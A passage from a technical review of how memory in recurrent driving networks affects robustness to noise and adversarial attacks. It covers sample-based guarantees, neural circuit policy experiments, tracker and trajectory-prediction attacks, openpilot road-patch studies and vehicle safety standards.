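The proof uses a network that runs for a single step with a fixed observation. Only the hidden state varies, so the calculation is the same as for a feedforward network. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, had already shown that counting the unsafe inputs of feedforward networks is #P-complete. They built a network from a 3SAT problem so that each unsafe input corresponds to exactly one solution. If the problem has three variables and the network is unsafe on three of the eight combinations of true and false, the problem has three solutions.

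The hardness therefore does not come from memory. The result is also limited to exact counts, and an estimate with a margin of error can take much less computation.

### What 38,000 samples can prove

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed. With N independent samples, the probability that the measured share differs from the true share by ε or more is at most 2e^{−2Nε²}. To keep this probability below δ, the engineer needs

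N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, δ is 0.001 and N is 7.601/0.0002, or about 38,000. N is the same for a network with 8 hidden units and one with 8 million. Halving the error to 0.005 takes four times as many samples, about 152,000, while keeping the error at 0.01 and raising the confidence to 99.9999% takes about 73,000.

For RNN-ProVe, these must be samples that the classifier accepts. If it accepts about one state in eight, the program has to draw about 300,000. The classifier's mistakes also count towards the total error. In an example by Marzari and Marchesini, a total error of 5% consists of 1% for the classifier's measured error rate, 2% for uncertainty about that rate and 2% for sampling. If the engineer wants a total error of 1%, a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time reaches that limit before the other two errors are added.

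Those mistakes can affect the result by more than this sum. The theorem limits the error as a share of the full range of hidden states, but RNN-ProVe reports a share of the accepted states, which make up only about an eighth of that range. If the classifier wrongly accepts states that fill 1% of the full range, they make up about 8% of the accepted states. The classifier may also reject feasible states that never occurred during training, and taking more samples from the accepted region would not reveal that.

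The share of violating states is also not a crash rate, because RNN-ProVe gives every accepted hidden state the same weight, while on the road some states may occur constantly and others almost never.

Bounding the rate of rare crashes takes far more samples. If 38,000 independent test drives end without a crash, the crash rate could still be as high as one in 5,500, at 99.9% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 6.9 million drives without a crash.

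Random tests are also weak evidence about attacks. If one noise pattern in a million causes a crash, 38,000 random patterns will probably miss it, but an attacker who knows the weights can search for it. Smoothing's guarantee holds against such attacks up to its radius because the proof bounds the worst case and uses samples only to estimate p. RNN-ProVe gives no guarantee against them because it varies the hidden state and leaves the current observation unchanged.

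These estimates apply only to the conditions that produced the samples, so tests in clear weather give no guarantee for fog. The samples must also be independent. A camera records 38,000 frames in about 32 minutes, but successive frames show nearly the same scene and leave the network in nearly the same hidden state, so they provide far less evidence than 38,000 independent samples.

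## Experiments on recurrent driving policies under noise and attack

Computed proofs cover only small networks, so most evidence about camera-based driving policies comes from test drives. These tests can show whether memory makes a policy more or less sensitive to noise and attacks, provided the policies being compared are otherwise alike.

### A 19-neuron controller on a real car

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) let a very small recurrent network steer a car while they added noise to its camera images. Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), describes the experiment in more detail.

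The study compared a convolutional network (CNN), which steered from the latest frame alone, with three recurrent networks. Each recurrent network used five convolutional layers to reduce a frame to 32 features, then passed these to an LSTM with 64 units, a continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN) with 64 units, or a neural circuit policy (NCP) with 19 units. In the CT-RNN and NCP, the hidden state changes according to differential equations, which a program solves in small steps. The NCP took six steps for each camera frame.

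The NCP's wiring imitates the nervous system of a roundworm. Twelve neurons receive the image features and pass signals to six "command" neurons, which drive a single output neuron. Only the command neurons connect back to one another, but every neuron keeps its own state. A neuron's inputs also change how quickly its state responds, much as a gate does in an LSTM.

For tests on recordings, the team collected about five hours of driving around Boston. For the live test, they trained the networks on 94 minutes of human driving on a private track. The table gives the size of each network and its squared error on both sets of recordings:

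| Network | Parameters outside the recurrent part | Parameters in the recurrent part | Test error, Boston | Validation error, track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 5,068,900 | None | 4.28 | 6.44 |
| LSTM | 79,420 | 24,897 | 3.17 | 3.70 |
| CT-RNN | 79,420 | 6,273 | 3.43 | 4.62 |
| NCP | 79,420 | 1,065 | 3.22 | 5.09 |

The Boston figures are averages over ten splits of the data, with standard deviations of about 4 to 5, so the gap of 0.05 between the LSTM and the NCP is negligible. Memory did not guarantee a lower error, since a GRU averaged 5.06, worse than the CNN.

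On the track, the networks steered the car at a constant 4.47 metres per second (16 km/h). Each drove five laps with clean images. In the noisy laps, a program added independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 to the pixel values, which ranged from 0 to 1. At the highest level, the standard deviation was 0.55, more than half the range from black to white. Whenever the car left the road, the safety driver steered it back and the team recorded a crash.

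Hasani charts the number of crashes at each noise level and concludes that the NCP was significantly more resilient than the other networks. He also shows two places on the track where the CNN and the LSTM left the road at the highest noise level, while the CT-RNN and the NCP stayed on it. The LSTM has a memory, so having one was not enough to keep the car on the road.

The sample is small. Hasani's text gives two laps per noise level, although the caption of his chart gives three. The team used the same random seed for every network, which makes the comparison fairer but provides little evidence about other noise patterns. The same network might also have driven differently after a second training run.

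### Recorded data and live driving

*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* reports that the LSTM had the lowest error on recordings but drove badly under noise. Low prediction error is thus weak evidence of good driving, and Tampuu and colleagues likewise cite a weak correlation between the two for 45 driving models.

Hasani considers recurrent networks especially vulnerable to the move from recordings to the road because they rely heavily on past observations. On the road, those observations result from the network's own driving rather than that of a human who kept the car in its lane. After a steering error, the hidden state therefore contains views that the network may never have seen in training.

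However, the LSTM's poor driving under noise does not show how much of the problem came from this feedback, because the recordings were clean and the difficult laps were noisy. Running the LSTM on noisy recordings would show how much error the noise causes before the car's movement affects the images.

The test runs were also much longer than the training sequences. The recurrent networks trained on 16 frames at a time, or 0.53 seconds, in which the car travels about 2.4 metres at the test speed. In one minute on the track, they processed 1,800 frames. Hasani notes that the states of his LSTM and CT-RNN had no fixed limits and could keep growing on such long runs, so he clipped them to between −5 and 5. Clipping stops errors from building up beyond those limits, but it also erases any real information stored there. Hasani does not report how the LSTM drove without clipping.

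### Differences other than memory

The comparison between the CNN and the NCP does not isolate the effect of memory. The CNN had about 63 times as many parameters in total and learned from single frames rather than sequences. It was also trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units to prevent overfitting.

The three recurrent networks had image layers of the same design, but Hasani trained these layers at different learning rates, which he had tuned on recorded data. The rate was 0.000025 for the NCP and 20 times as high, 0.0005, for the LSTM and CT-RNN. The NCP's image layers may therefore have learned features less sensitive to noise, regardless of which recurrent network followed them.

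Hasani's analysis of the image layers makes this explanation more plausible. For each network, he calculated which parts of the image had the strongest effect on these layers, with and without noise, and measured how similar the two maps were over 200 frames. Noise changed the NCP's maps least. But the image layers process each frame separately, so the hidden state can only have stabilized the maps by influencing what these layers learned during training.

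Hasani also found that the activity of the NCP's neurons changed more smoothly than that of the other networks. He measured this by the largest change in each neuron from one time step to the next, so a network that ignored the camera and always steered straight ahead would score perfectly. He calls the result a Lipschitz constant, but it describes change over time, not the response to a change in the input, which is what the Lipschitz constants in robustness certificates describe.

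Training noise probably explains little of the difference between the recurrent networks. Hasani describes adding artificial shadows to all the models' training images but does not mention random pixel noise.

The test favoured networks with memory because each frame had fresh random noise, which a network could reduce by averaging over several frames. The test is much less informative about attacks, because a network might withstand large random errors and still fail under a far smaller one that an attacker chose. The camera images had 200 × 78 pixels in three colours, or 46,800 values, so noise with a variance of 0.1 has a Euclidean length of about 68 per frame, roughly 80 times the length of an error of one grey level in every value.

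An engineer could isolate the effect of memory by training two copies of the same recurrent network on identical, fixed image layers. One copy would keep its hidden state between frames, and the other would reset it to zero before every frame, during both training and testing. Training each version several times would show whether any difference between them was larger than the normal variation between runs.

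### Noise in a parking robot

In an earlier experiment in his thesis, Hasani used the same kind of neuron to park a small mobile robot. The circuit had 39 neurons and 49 trainable parameters, and he designed its wiring by hand. When he added noise to its inputs, the circuit filtered out most of it before the output. The robot could still park reasonably well when the noise was as large as the output signal.

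Averaging delayed the output slightly, as it usually does. Hasani suggests that each neuron smooths rapid changes, like a capacitor. In the standard networks he tested, including LSTMs, the noise passed through all the layers and distorted the output.

All these networks used past inputs, so the difference came from how each network used them. But the comparison favoured the circuit, because Hasani trained the other networks to reproduce its outputs. The largest LSTM had 102,928 parameters and matched those outputs closely when there was no noise. This again shows that a network can imitate a controller accurately on clean data without learning its resistance to noise.

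### Wiring and synapses

Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference*, tested whether the NCP's advantage came from its neurons or its wiring. They compared two kinds of neuron. With "electrical" synapses, which give an ordinary CT-RNN, the state x of a neuron follows

dx/dt = −r·x + (a term that depends on the inputs)

where training fixes the rate of forgetting, r. "Chemical" synapses give the liquid time-constant (LTC) neuron of the original NCP, in which r also depends on the current inputs. As with an LSTM's forget gate, noise in the image can therefore change how quickly the neuron forgets.

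Farsang and colleagues trained five types of network on summer and winter recordings. They varied the brightness, contrast and colour of the training images but added no Gaussian noise. They also trained the networks to recover when the car was pointing the wrong way. For the live tests, they did 125 runs per season and noise level in VISTA, a simulator that creates new camera views from recorded drives.

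The table gives the error on recordings and the share of runs in which the car left the road at a noise variance of 0.2:

| Neurons and wiring | Parameters | Error on recordings | Crashes, summer | Crashes, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 LTC, NCP wiring | 1,833 | 0.173 | 11% | 1% |
| 19 LTC, fully connected | 6,365 | 0.200 | 18% | 2% |
| 19 CT-RNN, NCP wiring | 482 | 0.174 | 20% | 8% |
| 64 CT-RNN, NCP wiring | 1,828 | 0.163 | 5% | 3% |
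| 64 CT-RNN, fully connected | 8,320 | 0.219 | 68% | 25% |

At a noise variance of 0.1, only the fully connected CT-RNN crashed, on 9% of summer runs and 6% of winter runs. It also crashed on 2% of winter runs without noise. The other four types never crashed in 125 runs under either condition. If the runs were independent, the true crash rate for each of these four types could still be as high as 2.4%, at 95% confidence.

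With the number of neurons held at 64, the NCP wiring reduced the CT-RNN's summer crashes from 68% to 5%. It also removed more than three quarters of the parameters, so the experiment can't show whether the pattern of connections or their number caused the drop. For LTC neurons, the reduction from 18% to 11% is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The evidence that chemical synapses prevent crashes is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. With 19 neurons and the same wiring, the LTC network crashed less often than the CT-RNN, but it had almost four times as many parameters. When both had about 1,830 parameters, the LTC network crashed more often in summer (11% against 5%) and less often in winter (1% against 3%), though neither difference is clear with 125 runs. The CT-RNN with NCP wiring also did better with 64 neurons than with 19, so a smaller network is not necessarily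 more robust.

Smooth steering did not reliably indicate safe driving. Farsang and colleagues measured the largest change in a network's output between time steps. In summer without noise, the fully connected CT-RNN tied for the smoothest output at 0.0076, compared with 0.0081 for the LTC network with NCP wiring. With a noise variance of 0.1, the values rose to a similar 0.0126 for the CT-RNN and 0.0115 for the LTC network, but only the CT-RNN left the road. A controller that responds too weakly to a bend can steer smoothly and still leave the road.

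Error on recordings predicted driving performance fairly well, unlike in the 2020 study. The network with the lowest error had the fewest summer crashes at the higher noise level, and the one with the highest error had the most, but five networks are too few to establish a general rule. When Farsang and colleagues gave more weight to errors on sharp bends, the fully connected LTC network had the lowest error, although it crashed on 18% of noisy summer runs.

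Four of the six authors had also worked on the original car experiment, so this was not an independent replication. All five types of network were recurrent, so the results compare memory designs and don't show whether a policy should have memory. Farsang and colleagues also found that noise changed the image layers' attention least in the LTC network with NCP wiring. As in the earlier study, this is evidence about the image layers, which have no memory.

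### How history helps against an attack

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence that memory can help. They trained a second network to attack a policy by changing its observations within a limit. Finding the worst attack on a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the attacker is rewarded when the policy does badly. The trained attacker produced much stronger attacks than earlier methods.

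They then alternated between training policies and training such attackers, and found that policies with an LSTM could be more robust than feedforward ones. Because both kinds of policy faced the same kind of training and attack, this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of memory than the tests with camera images. However, an LSTM layer has more parameters than an ordinary layer of the same width, so size may still have contributed. The tasks involved simulated robots rather than cars.

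Past readings can expose an error in the latest one. Suppose a car measures its distance from the lane centre, and an attacker can change each reading by up to 0.2 metres. The first reading is 0.5 metres, so the true offset is between 0.3 and 0.7. The car then moves 0.1 metres towards the centre, which shifts the range to between 0.2 and 0.6. If the next reading is 0.7, the offset must also be between 0.5 and 0.9, so only offsets between 0.5 and 0.6 fit both readings. A controller with memory can therefore narrow the range to 0.1 metres, compared with 0.4 metres from the latest reading alone.

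If the second reading were 1.2 metres, the two ranges would not overlap. The controller could then detect that at least one reading was wrong by more than 0.2 metres, or that the car had not moved as expected. With only the second reading, it would have no sign that anything was wrong.

But an attacker can defeat this check by keeping the error constant. Suppose the true offset falls from 0.5 to 0.4 metres and the attacker adds 0.2 to both readings. The first reading is 0.7, so the true offset could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. After the car moves, this range becomes 0.4 to 0.8. The second reading, 0.6, gives the same range, so the controller learns nothing from comparing them. Past readings help most against errors that conflict with the car's known movement, and an attacker who understands the car can avoid such errors.

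The policy also has to learn this kind of comparison. Training against an attacker rewards an LSTM for checking one reading against another, while training only on clean observations does little to encourage it. Without adversarial training, an LSTM may therefore not benefit from its memory and could be much less robust.

### Attacks planned over several steps

In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied learned attacks to a policy that controls a car's acceleration in traffic. The policy observes the car's own speed and heading, and the distance, direction and speed of the six nearest vehicles relative to the car.

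At each step, the attacker chooses a target acceleration for the car. A gradient calculation then finds a change to the observation that pushes the policy towards that target. The attacker earns a reward only for collisions, so it has no incentive to merely make the ride slow or uncomfortable. It can also accept a small immediate effect if that leads to a collision later.

Fan and colleagues contrast multi-step attacks with attacks that maximize the error in the policy's action at each step. A small error can matter more if it persists. For example, accelerating by an extra 0.5 metres per second squared for two seconds makes the car one metre per second faster and brings it one metre closer to the vehicle in front. These effects accumulate even if the policy has no memory, so the success of a multi-step attack is not evidence that a hidden state carried the error.

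Their defence trains the policy against this attacker under two constraints. One penalizes actions with a high collision risk, and the other keeps the policy's actions similar whether or not the observation is attacked. They report that the defence raised the success rate by at least 27.9% over earlier methods. The experiment compares training methods, so it does not show whether memory would have helped. The observation already includes the relative speeds of other vehicles, which removes one common reason for using memory.

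### Attention-based policies

*Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning* (2025) tests five attention-based models in a closed loop on CarRacing, a simple driving game in which the network chooses steering actions from a fixed list. For the noise tests, the game changes the colour and texture of the background but not the shape of the track.

An unfamiliar background is a different challenge from the pixel noise in the NCP experiments. If it stays the same from frame to frame, averaging over frames does not remove it. The image layers have to recognise the road despite the new background, and a longer memory may not help. A policy could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

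The closed-loop comparison in *Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning* covers only attention-based models, while Farsang and colleagues tested only recurrent ones. The two studies used different simulators, images and disturbances, so their results cannot be combined to rank the two approaches. For a company such as comma.ai, which replaced a GRU with a fixed-length history, a useful test would run both designs on the same image features under the same noise, steady offsets and learned attacks.

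## Tests on vehicle perception pipelines and the demands of safety standards

In a modular driving system, an error in a camera image passes through several components before it affects the steering, and any of them may store it. In the three main studies, researchers attacked a tracker, several motion predictors and a lane detector, but none of them compared a recurrent network with a matching one that has no memory.

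### A tracker that follows the wrong box

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) attacks the most common kind of tracker, which uses a Kalman filter to store each road user's position and velocity. At every frame, the filter predicts each road user's box. The tracker matches the detector's boxes to these predictions by how much they overlap, and the filter then corrects its position and velocity towards the matched box. Like a recurrent neural network, the filter carries a state from one frame to the next, but its rules are written by an engineer rather than learned.

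The tracker uses two thresholds to limit the effect of the detector's mistakes. It starts a new track only after the detector has detected an object for H frames, and it deletes a track only after R frames without a match. At 30 frames a second, the recommended settings are H = 6 and R = 60, or 0.2 and 2 seconds.

These settings make it very hard to remove a car from the tracker's output just by hiding it from the detector, because the attacker has to hide it for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues conclude that this takes a success rate of over 98% per frame. Even at 98.3%, only about 36% of attempts would last all 60 frames, assuming the attack's success in each frame is independent of the others.

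Giving the filter a false velocity is much easier. Suppose a parked car's true 40-pixel-wide box stays at position 0 in the image. Each correction moves the filter's position estimate by 0.6 of the gap between prediction and detection, and changes its velocity estimate by 0.3 of the gap per frame. A match requires an overlap of at least 0.3, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

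If an attacker makes the box appear 20 pixels to one side for a single frame, the filter stores a position of 12 pixels and a velocity of 6 pixels per frame, so it predicts a position of 18 pixels for the next frame. The true box still overlaps this prediction by 0.38, so the tracker matches it, and the prediction error falls to 7.8 pixels and then to 1.4.

If the attacker moves the box again on the second frame, to 20 pixels beyond the prediction, the position becomes 30 and the velocity 12. The next predicted box is at 42 and does not overlap the true box. The filter gets no further corrections, and the false track moves 12 pixels per frame until the tracker deletes it.

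The filter itself is stable, since its errors fade quickly as long as it receives the right box. The lasting harm comes from the matching step, which stops the corrections once the error is large enough. A stability proof for the filter alone would therefore miss this failure. A verifier would also have to analyse the matching, and ten boxes and ten tracks can be matched one-to-one in about 3.6 million ways.

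For up to two seconds, a false track of a parked car can look like a vehicle pulling into the lane, which may cause an emergency stop. If an attacker instead moves the track of a car ahead out of the lane, the tracker needs 0.2 seconds to start a new track for the real car. At 30 metres per second, the vehicle behind travels six metres in that time.

Jia and colleagues tested both cases on 20 video clips they selected by hand from a random sample of 100. On average, the attack had to alter two or three consecutive frames. Altering three frames succeeded almost every time, and altering one worked in 50% or 30% of cases, depending on how strongly the filter trusted new detections. An earlier attack that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time unless it lasted for all R frames.

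An attack counted as successful if the real car's box no longer matched any existing track when the attack stopped. The study shows that the same memory that can protect against missing detections can also prolong the effect of false ones. It altered recorded video digitally, so it does not show how often a printed pattern would work on the road or how often a false track would cause a crash.

### Small changes to another vehicle's path

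In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested whether another driver could mislead a car's prediction module by deviating slightly from a normal path. The other vehicle really follows the altered path, so the forecast can be wrong even when the observing car's sensors measure every position correctly. Limiting sensor error therefore does not protect against this attack.

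All three predictors in the study were recurrent. FQA used an LSTM, GRIP++ combined convolutional layers with a GRU, and Trajectron++ used both an LSTM and a GRU. Each forecast used a fixed history of two to three seconds and was independent of the previous forecast, so an unusual movement stopped affecting the forecasts once it was no longer in that history.

The attacker could shift each position by at most one metre and had to keep the vehicle's speed and acceleration within the normal range for the dataset. Across 100 scenarios from each of three datasets, the attack raised the average forecast error by 167%. In 62% of attacks, the forecast moved in the attacker's chosen direction by more than 1.85 metres on average, which is half a lane. On one urban driving dataset, the attack still raised the error by 86% when each shift was limited to 0.2 metres.

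Misleading every forecast for three seconds was harder than misleading one. On the same urban dataset, attacking a single forecast raised average error by 239%, while the sustained attack raised it by 142%. Successive forecasts share most of their history, so the attacker can't choose the best path for each one separately.

Predictors without recurrence can be this sensitive too. Suppose a predictor draws a straight line through the last two positions, recorded half a second apart, and extends it three seconds ahead. If the positions are off by 0.2 metres in opposite directions, the velocity estimate is wrong by 0.8 metres per second and the forecast by 2.6 metres. If the predictor instead fits a line to the last six positions, position errors of up to 0.2 metres can shift the forecast by at most about 0.87 metres, because no single position counts as much. Limits on acceleration would rule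 out some of these error patterns. Using a longer history reduces the effect of the attack but also makes the predictor slower to respond to a real turn.

Trajectron++ was the most accurate network on normal paths, but under attack FQA was more accurate than Trajectron++ on two of the three datasets. FQA relied mainly on the last two positions. Zhang and colleagues explain that most changes to earlier positions had little effect on FQA, while changes anywhere in the history could affect Trajectron++. The networks also differed in their inputs and architecture, so this comparison does not show that longer memory made Trajectron++ more sensitive.

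Giving Trajectron++ a road map, which the attacker could not change, reduced its average error by 22% on normal paths and by 31% under attack.

Zhang and colleagues also tested defences on the urban dataset, and assumed that the attacker knew which defence the car was using:

| Defence | Error under attack | Error on normal paths |
|---|---|---|
| Train on randomly altered paths and smooth all paths | −26% | +11% |
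| Smooth all paths without retraining | −13% | +28% |
| Smooth only suspicious paths without retraining | −12% | +6% |

A check for suspicious paths flagged those with frequent changes in acceleration. It caught 88% of attacks but also flagged 27% of normal paths. If one path in 10,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 3,000 would be genuine.

In one simulated case, the attack made a vehicle in the next lane appear to be moving into the car's path. The car's planning software then braked at 12 metres per second squared, harder than its limit for normal driving. The defences applied during training reduced the sideways forecast error from 1.27 to 0.91 metres, which halved the braking.

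Later work extended both the attacks and the defences. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used a model of vehicle motion to generate realistic paths that raised forecast errors by more than 50%. In simulation, these attacks could make the car leave the road or hit another vehicle. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) trained predictors on such attacks and added further variation to the training data. Performance improved by 46% under attack but worsened by 3% on normal data. The 46% improvement is not directly comparable with the 26% from Zhang and colleagues, because the experiments used different attacks.

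### Road patches and openpilot

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, designed road patches that looked dirty and made a lane detector detect the lane as bending to one side. Their main target was openpilot 0.7.0, released in December 2019, whose lane detector combined convolutional layers with a GRU. At each frame, the network received an image and 512 features it had computed on the previous frame.

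An error could also persist outside the network, even if the GRU were removed. The steering controller started each calculation from its previous solution, the steering system changed the wheel angle relative to the previous angle, and the car's position on the road affected the next image.

The steering system could turn the wheel by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds, or 1.25 degrees between camera frames. Sato and colleagues calculate that an attack on one frame could therefore move the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 72 km/h. This figure covers only the 50 milliseconds until the next frame. If the wheel kept the extra angle for a full second, the car would move about 400 times as far, or 12 centimetres, because the distance grows with the square of the time.

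To push the car out of its lane, the attacker had to mislead the network on many frames in a row. Sato and colleagues therefore calculated how each steering error would change the camera's later views. They compared this method with one that prepared the patch for many possible views of a single frame but ignored the car's response. With 36-metre patches, their method succeeded 100% of the time and the other method 50%. With 12-metre patches, the rates were 66% and 0%. Both methods were tested on the same recurrent network, so the difference came from whether the method accounted for the car's response.

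The main tests used 40 recorded clips, with attacks to the left and right in each. An attack counted as successful if the simulated car began to leave its lane within 2.5 seconds, a typical driver's reaction time. At least 97.5% of attacks succeeded, taking about 0.9 seconds on average.

Sato and colleagues also generated patches for two older versions:

| openpilot version | Memory | Success rate | Average time |
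|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5.9 | Plain RNN | 100% | 0.92 s |
| 0.6.6 | GRU, with batch normalization | 90% | 0.94 s |
| 0.7.0 | GRU | 100% | 0.89 s |

Gates gave no clear protection, though the versions also differed in other ways. For instance, the plain RNN model had 58% fewer weights than version 0.7.0. More importantly, every version was recurrent, so although the study is strong evidence that the lane detectors were vulnerable, it gives no reason to think their memory was the cause.

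In simulation with version 0.6.6, the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every attack. For a test on a real Toyota Camry, Sato and colleagues replaced the lane detector's output with false lane lines from the simulator. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten attacks and in none of the ten normal runs. This test bypassed the neural network, so it shows how the rest of the car responded to wrong lane lines.

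The car's other safety features did not prevent these collisions. The lane departure warning did not sound because it used the same false lane lines. The automatic emergency brake never activated. The forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten attacks, on average less than half a second before impact.

Simple image filters, such as blurring and compression, did not help either. At every setting that left normal driving unaffected, the patches succeeded at least 99% of the time.

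### Memory in newer perception systems

The tracker, the openpilot models and the predictors that Zhang and colleagues tested all date from 2020 or earlier, so the attack success rates measured on them may not apply to current systems. For example, openpilot has since replaced its GRU with a transformer that has two seconds of context.

If openpilot computes each stored frame's features from that frame alone, a road patch stops affecting the network two seconds after it leaves the camera's view. But at 72 km/h, a car takes 1.8 seconds to drive over a 36-metre patch, and the patch enters the camera's view before the car reaches it, so it could appear in every stored frame. A fixed window limits how long the network stays wrong after an attack, but it gives little protection during a sustained one.

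Sato and colleagues found no other production lane-centring system with public source code, so they could not test whether Tesla's or General Motors' system had the same weakness.

In recent research systems, how errors persist depends on how they combine past frames. The reliability score in RCT-AD, from 2026, has an effect similar to the weight a Kalman filter gives new detections. It should help when an image is blurred, but an attacker's false box may look clear and get a high score.

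A system that stores a top-down grid of the scene must shift the grid as the car moves, which adds another source of error. Suppose it underestimates the car's rotation by 0.05 degrees per frame. After 20 frames, the error reaches one degree and displaces a stored object 50 metres away by about 0.9 metres. New images can correct the position of a visible vehicle, but not that of a cyclist hidden behind a van. Using a fixed window of recent frames limits how long this error can build up, but the system also loses the cyclist once the last clear view falls outside it.

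### What the safety standards require

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that occur even when every component works as designed, such as when a camera system fails to detect worn lane markings in low sun. Manufacturers have to identify conditions that could trigger such failures, reduce the risk, and provide evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a network with memory, the trigger may be a sequence, such as glare just before a van hides a cyclist, and a test set of difficult single images would miss it.

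ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. Fog and ordinary sensor noise fall within its scope, but deliberate attacks generally call for a separate security assessment.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, design measures that limit the effects of failures, testing, and the evidence manufacturers need to argue that the system is safe.

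The United Nations rules on automated driving also rely on such an argument. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the January draft did not set a single performance threshold. A manufacturer therefore can't expect approval just because its network reaches a given certified radius.

WAM reports that manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. Vehicles must store safety-relevant data so that authorities can review it.

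In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir calls the rules "technology neutral". By that description, they apply equally to recurrent networks, fixed windows and conventional filters, and leave the manufacturer to address any risks from memory in its safety case.

According to the Korea Herald, the rules exclude assisted driving systems, so they would not cover a lane-centring system like the one Sato and colleagues attacked, which requires an attentive driver. Because reports differ on when the rules take effect, it is unclear whether they are binding as of October 2026.

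More detailed requirements may follow. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory standards for Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not rely on a person within their operating conditions. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, an official of the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the UN rules the start of an evolving framework, not a final validation of the technology.

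### A certificate within a lane-keeping safety case

The lane controller described earlier stores its last measured offset and, once a second, moves the car back by half of that value. If every measurement is accurate to within ε, the errors together can shift the car by at most 1.67ε. Sato and colleagues calculate that a Toyota RAV4 in the centre of a standard US highway lane has 0.735 metres to spare on each side. If ε is 0.3 metres, the shift is at most 0.5 metres, so a car that starts within 0.2 metres of the centre stays within 0.7 metres of it, just inside the lane.

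A certificate could prove this claim for an unlimited time on a straight road, if the car responds to steering as the model predicts. The proof would also assume that the measurements are accurate to within 0.3 metres, which verifiers cannot yet prove for a realistic camera network.

Tests can provide evidence for that assumption. If an engineer tests 100,000 independent stretches of road and never finds a larger error, the failure rate is below about one in 14,500, with 99.9% confidence. For a recurrent lane detector, the tests should include long drives, because short clips may never produce some of the hidden states that occur on the road. Like other estimates from samples, this one provides little evidence about how the detector would respond to a patch designed to deceive it.

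A car with a second, independent measurement can check the assumption while driving. Suppose a detailed map and satellite positioning together give the car's offset to within 0.1 metres. If the controller accepts the camera's measurement only when it is within 0.2 metres of that offset, every accepted value is within 0.3 metres of the truth. The certificate then depends on the accuracy of the second measurement instead of the accuracy of the camera network. The car also needs a safe response when the two measurements disagree, because map and positioning errors can cause false alarms.

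One response is to reset the memory to zero, which removes a stored error but also discards useful information. In this example, the controller then makes no correction for one second. If the car is 0.5 metres from the centre at the time of the reset, and later measurements are again accurate to within 0.3 metres, the simple bound allows a drift of up to 1 metre from the centre, which is outside the lane. The bound therefore guarantees that the car stays in the lane after a reset only if the car is within 0.235 metres of the centre when the reset occurs. Farther out, the engineer needs a more precise proof or another response, such as a controlled stop using the second measurement. A recurrent lane detector may also need several frames to become accurate again after a reset.

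Once the car is in service, the manufacturer has to monitor how often the measurements disagree. If this happens more often than in the tests, the evidence for the safety case no longer holds. To investigate an incident, engineers also need a record of the hidden state, or enough earlier frames to reconstruct it. Storing all 512 features of openpilot 0.7.0 for every frame would take about 150 megabytes per hour at four bytes each.
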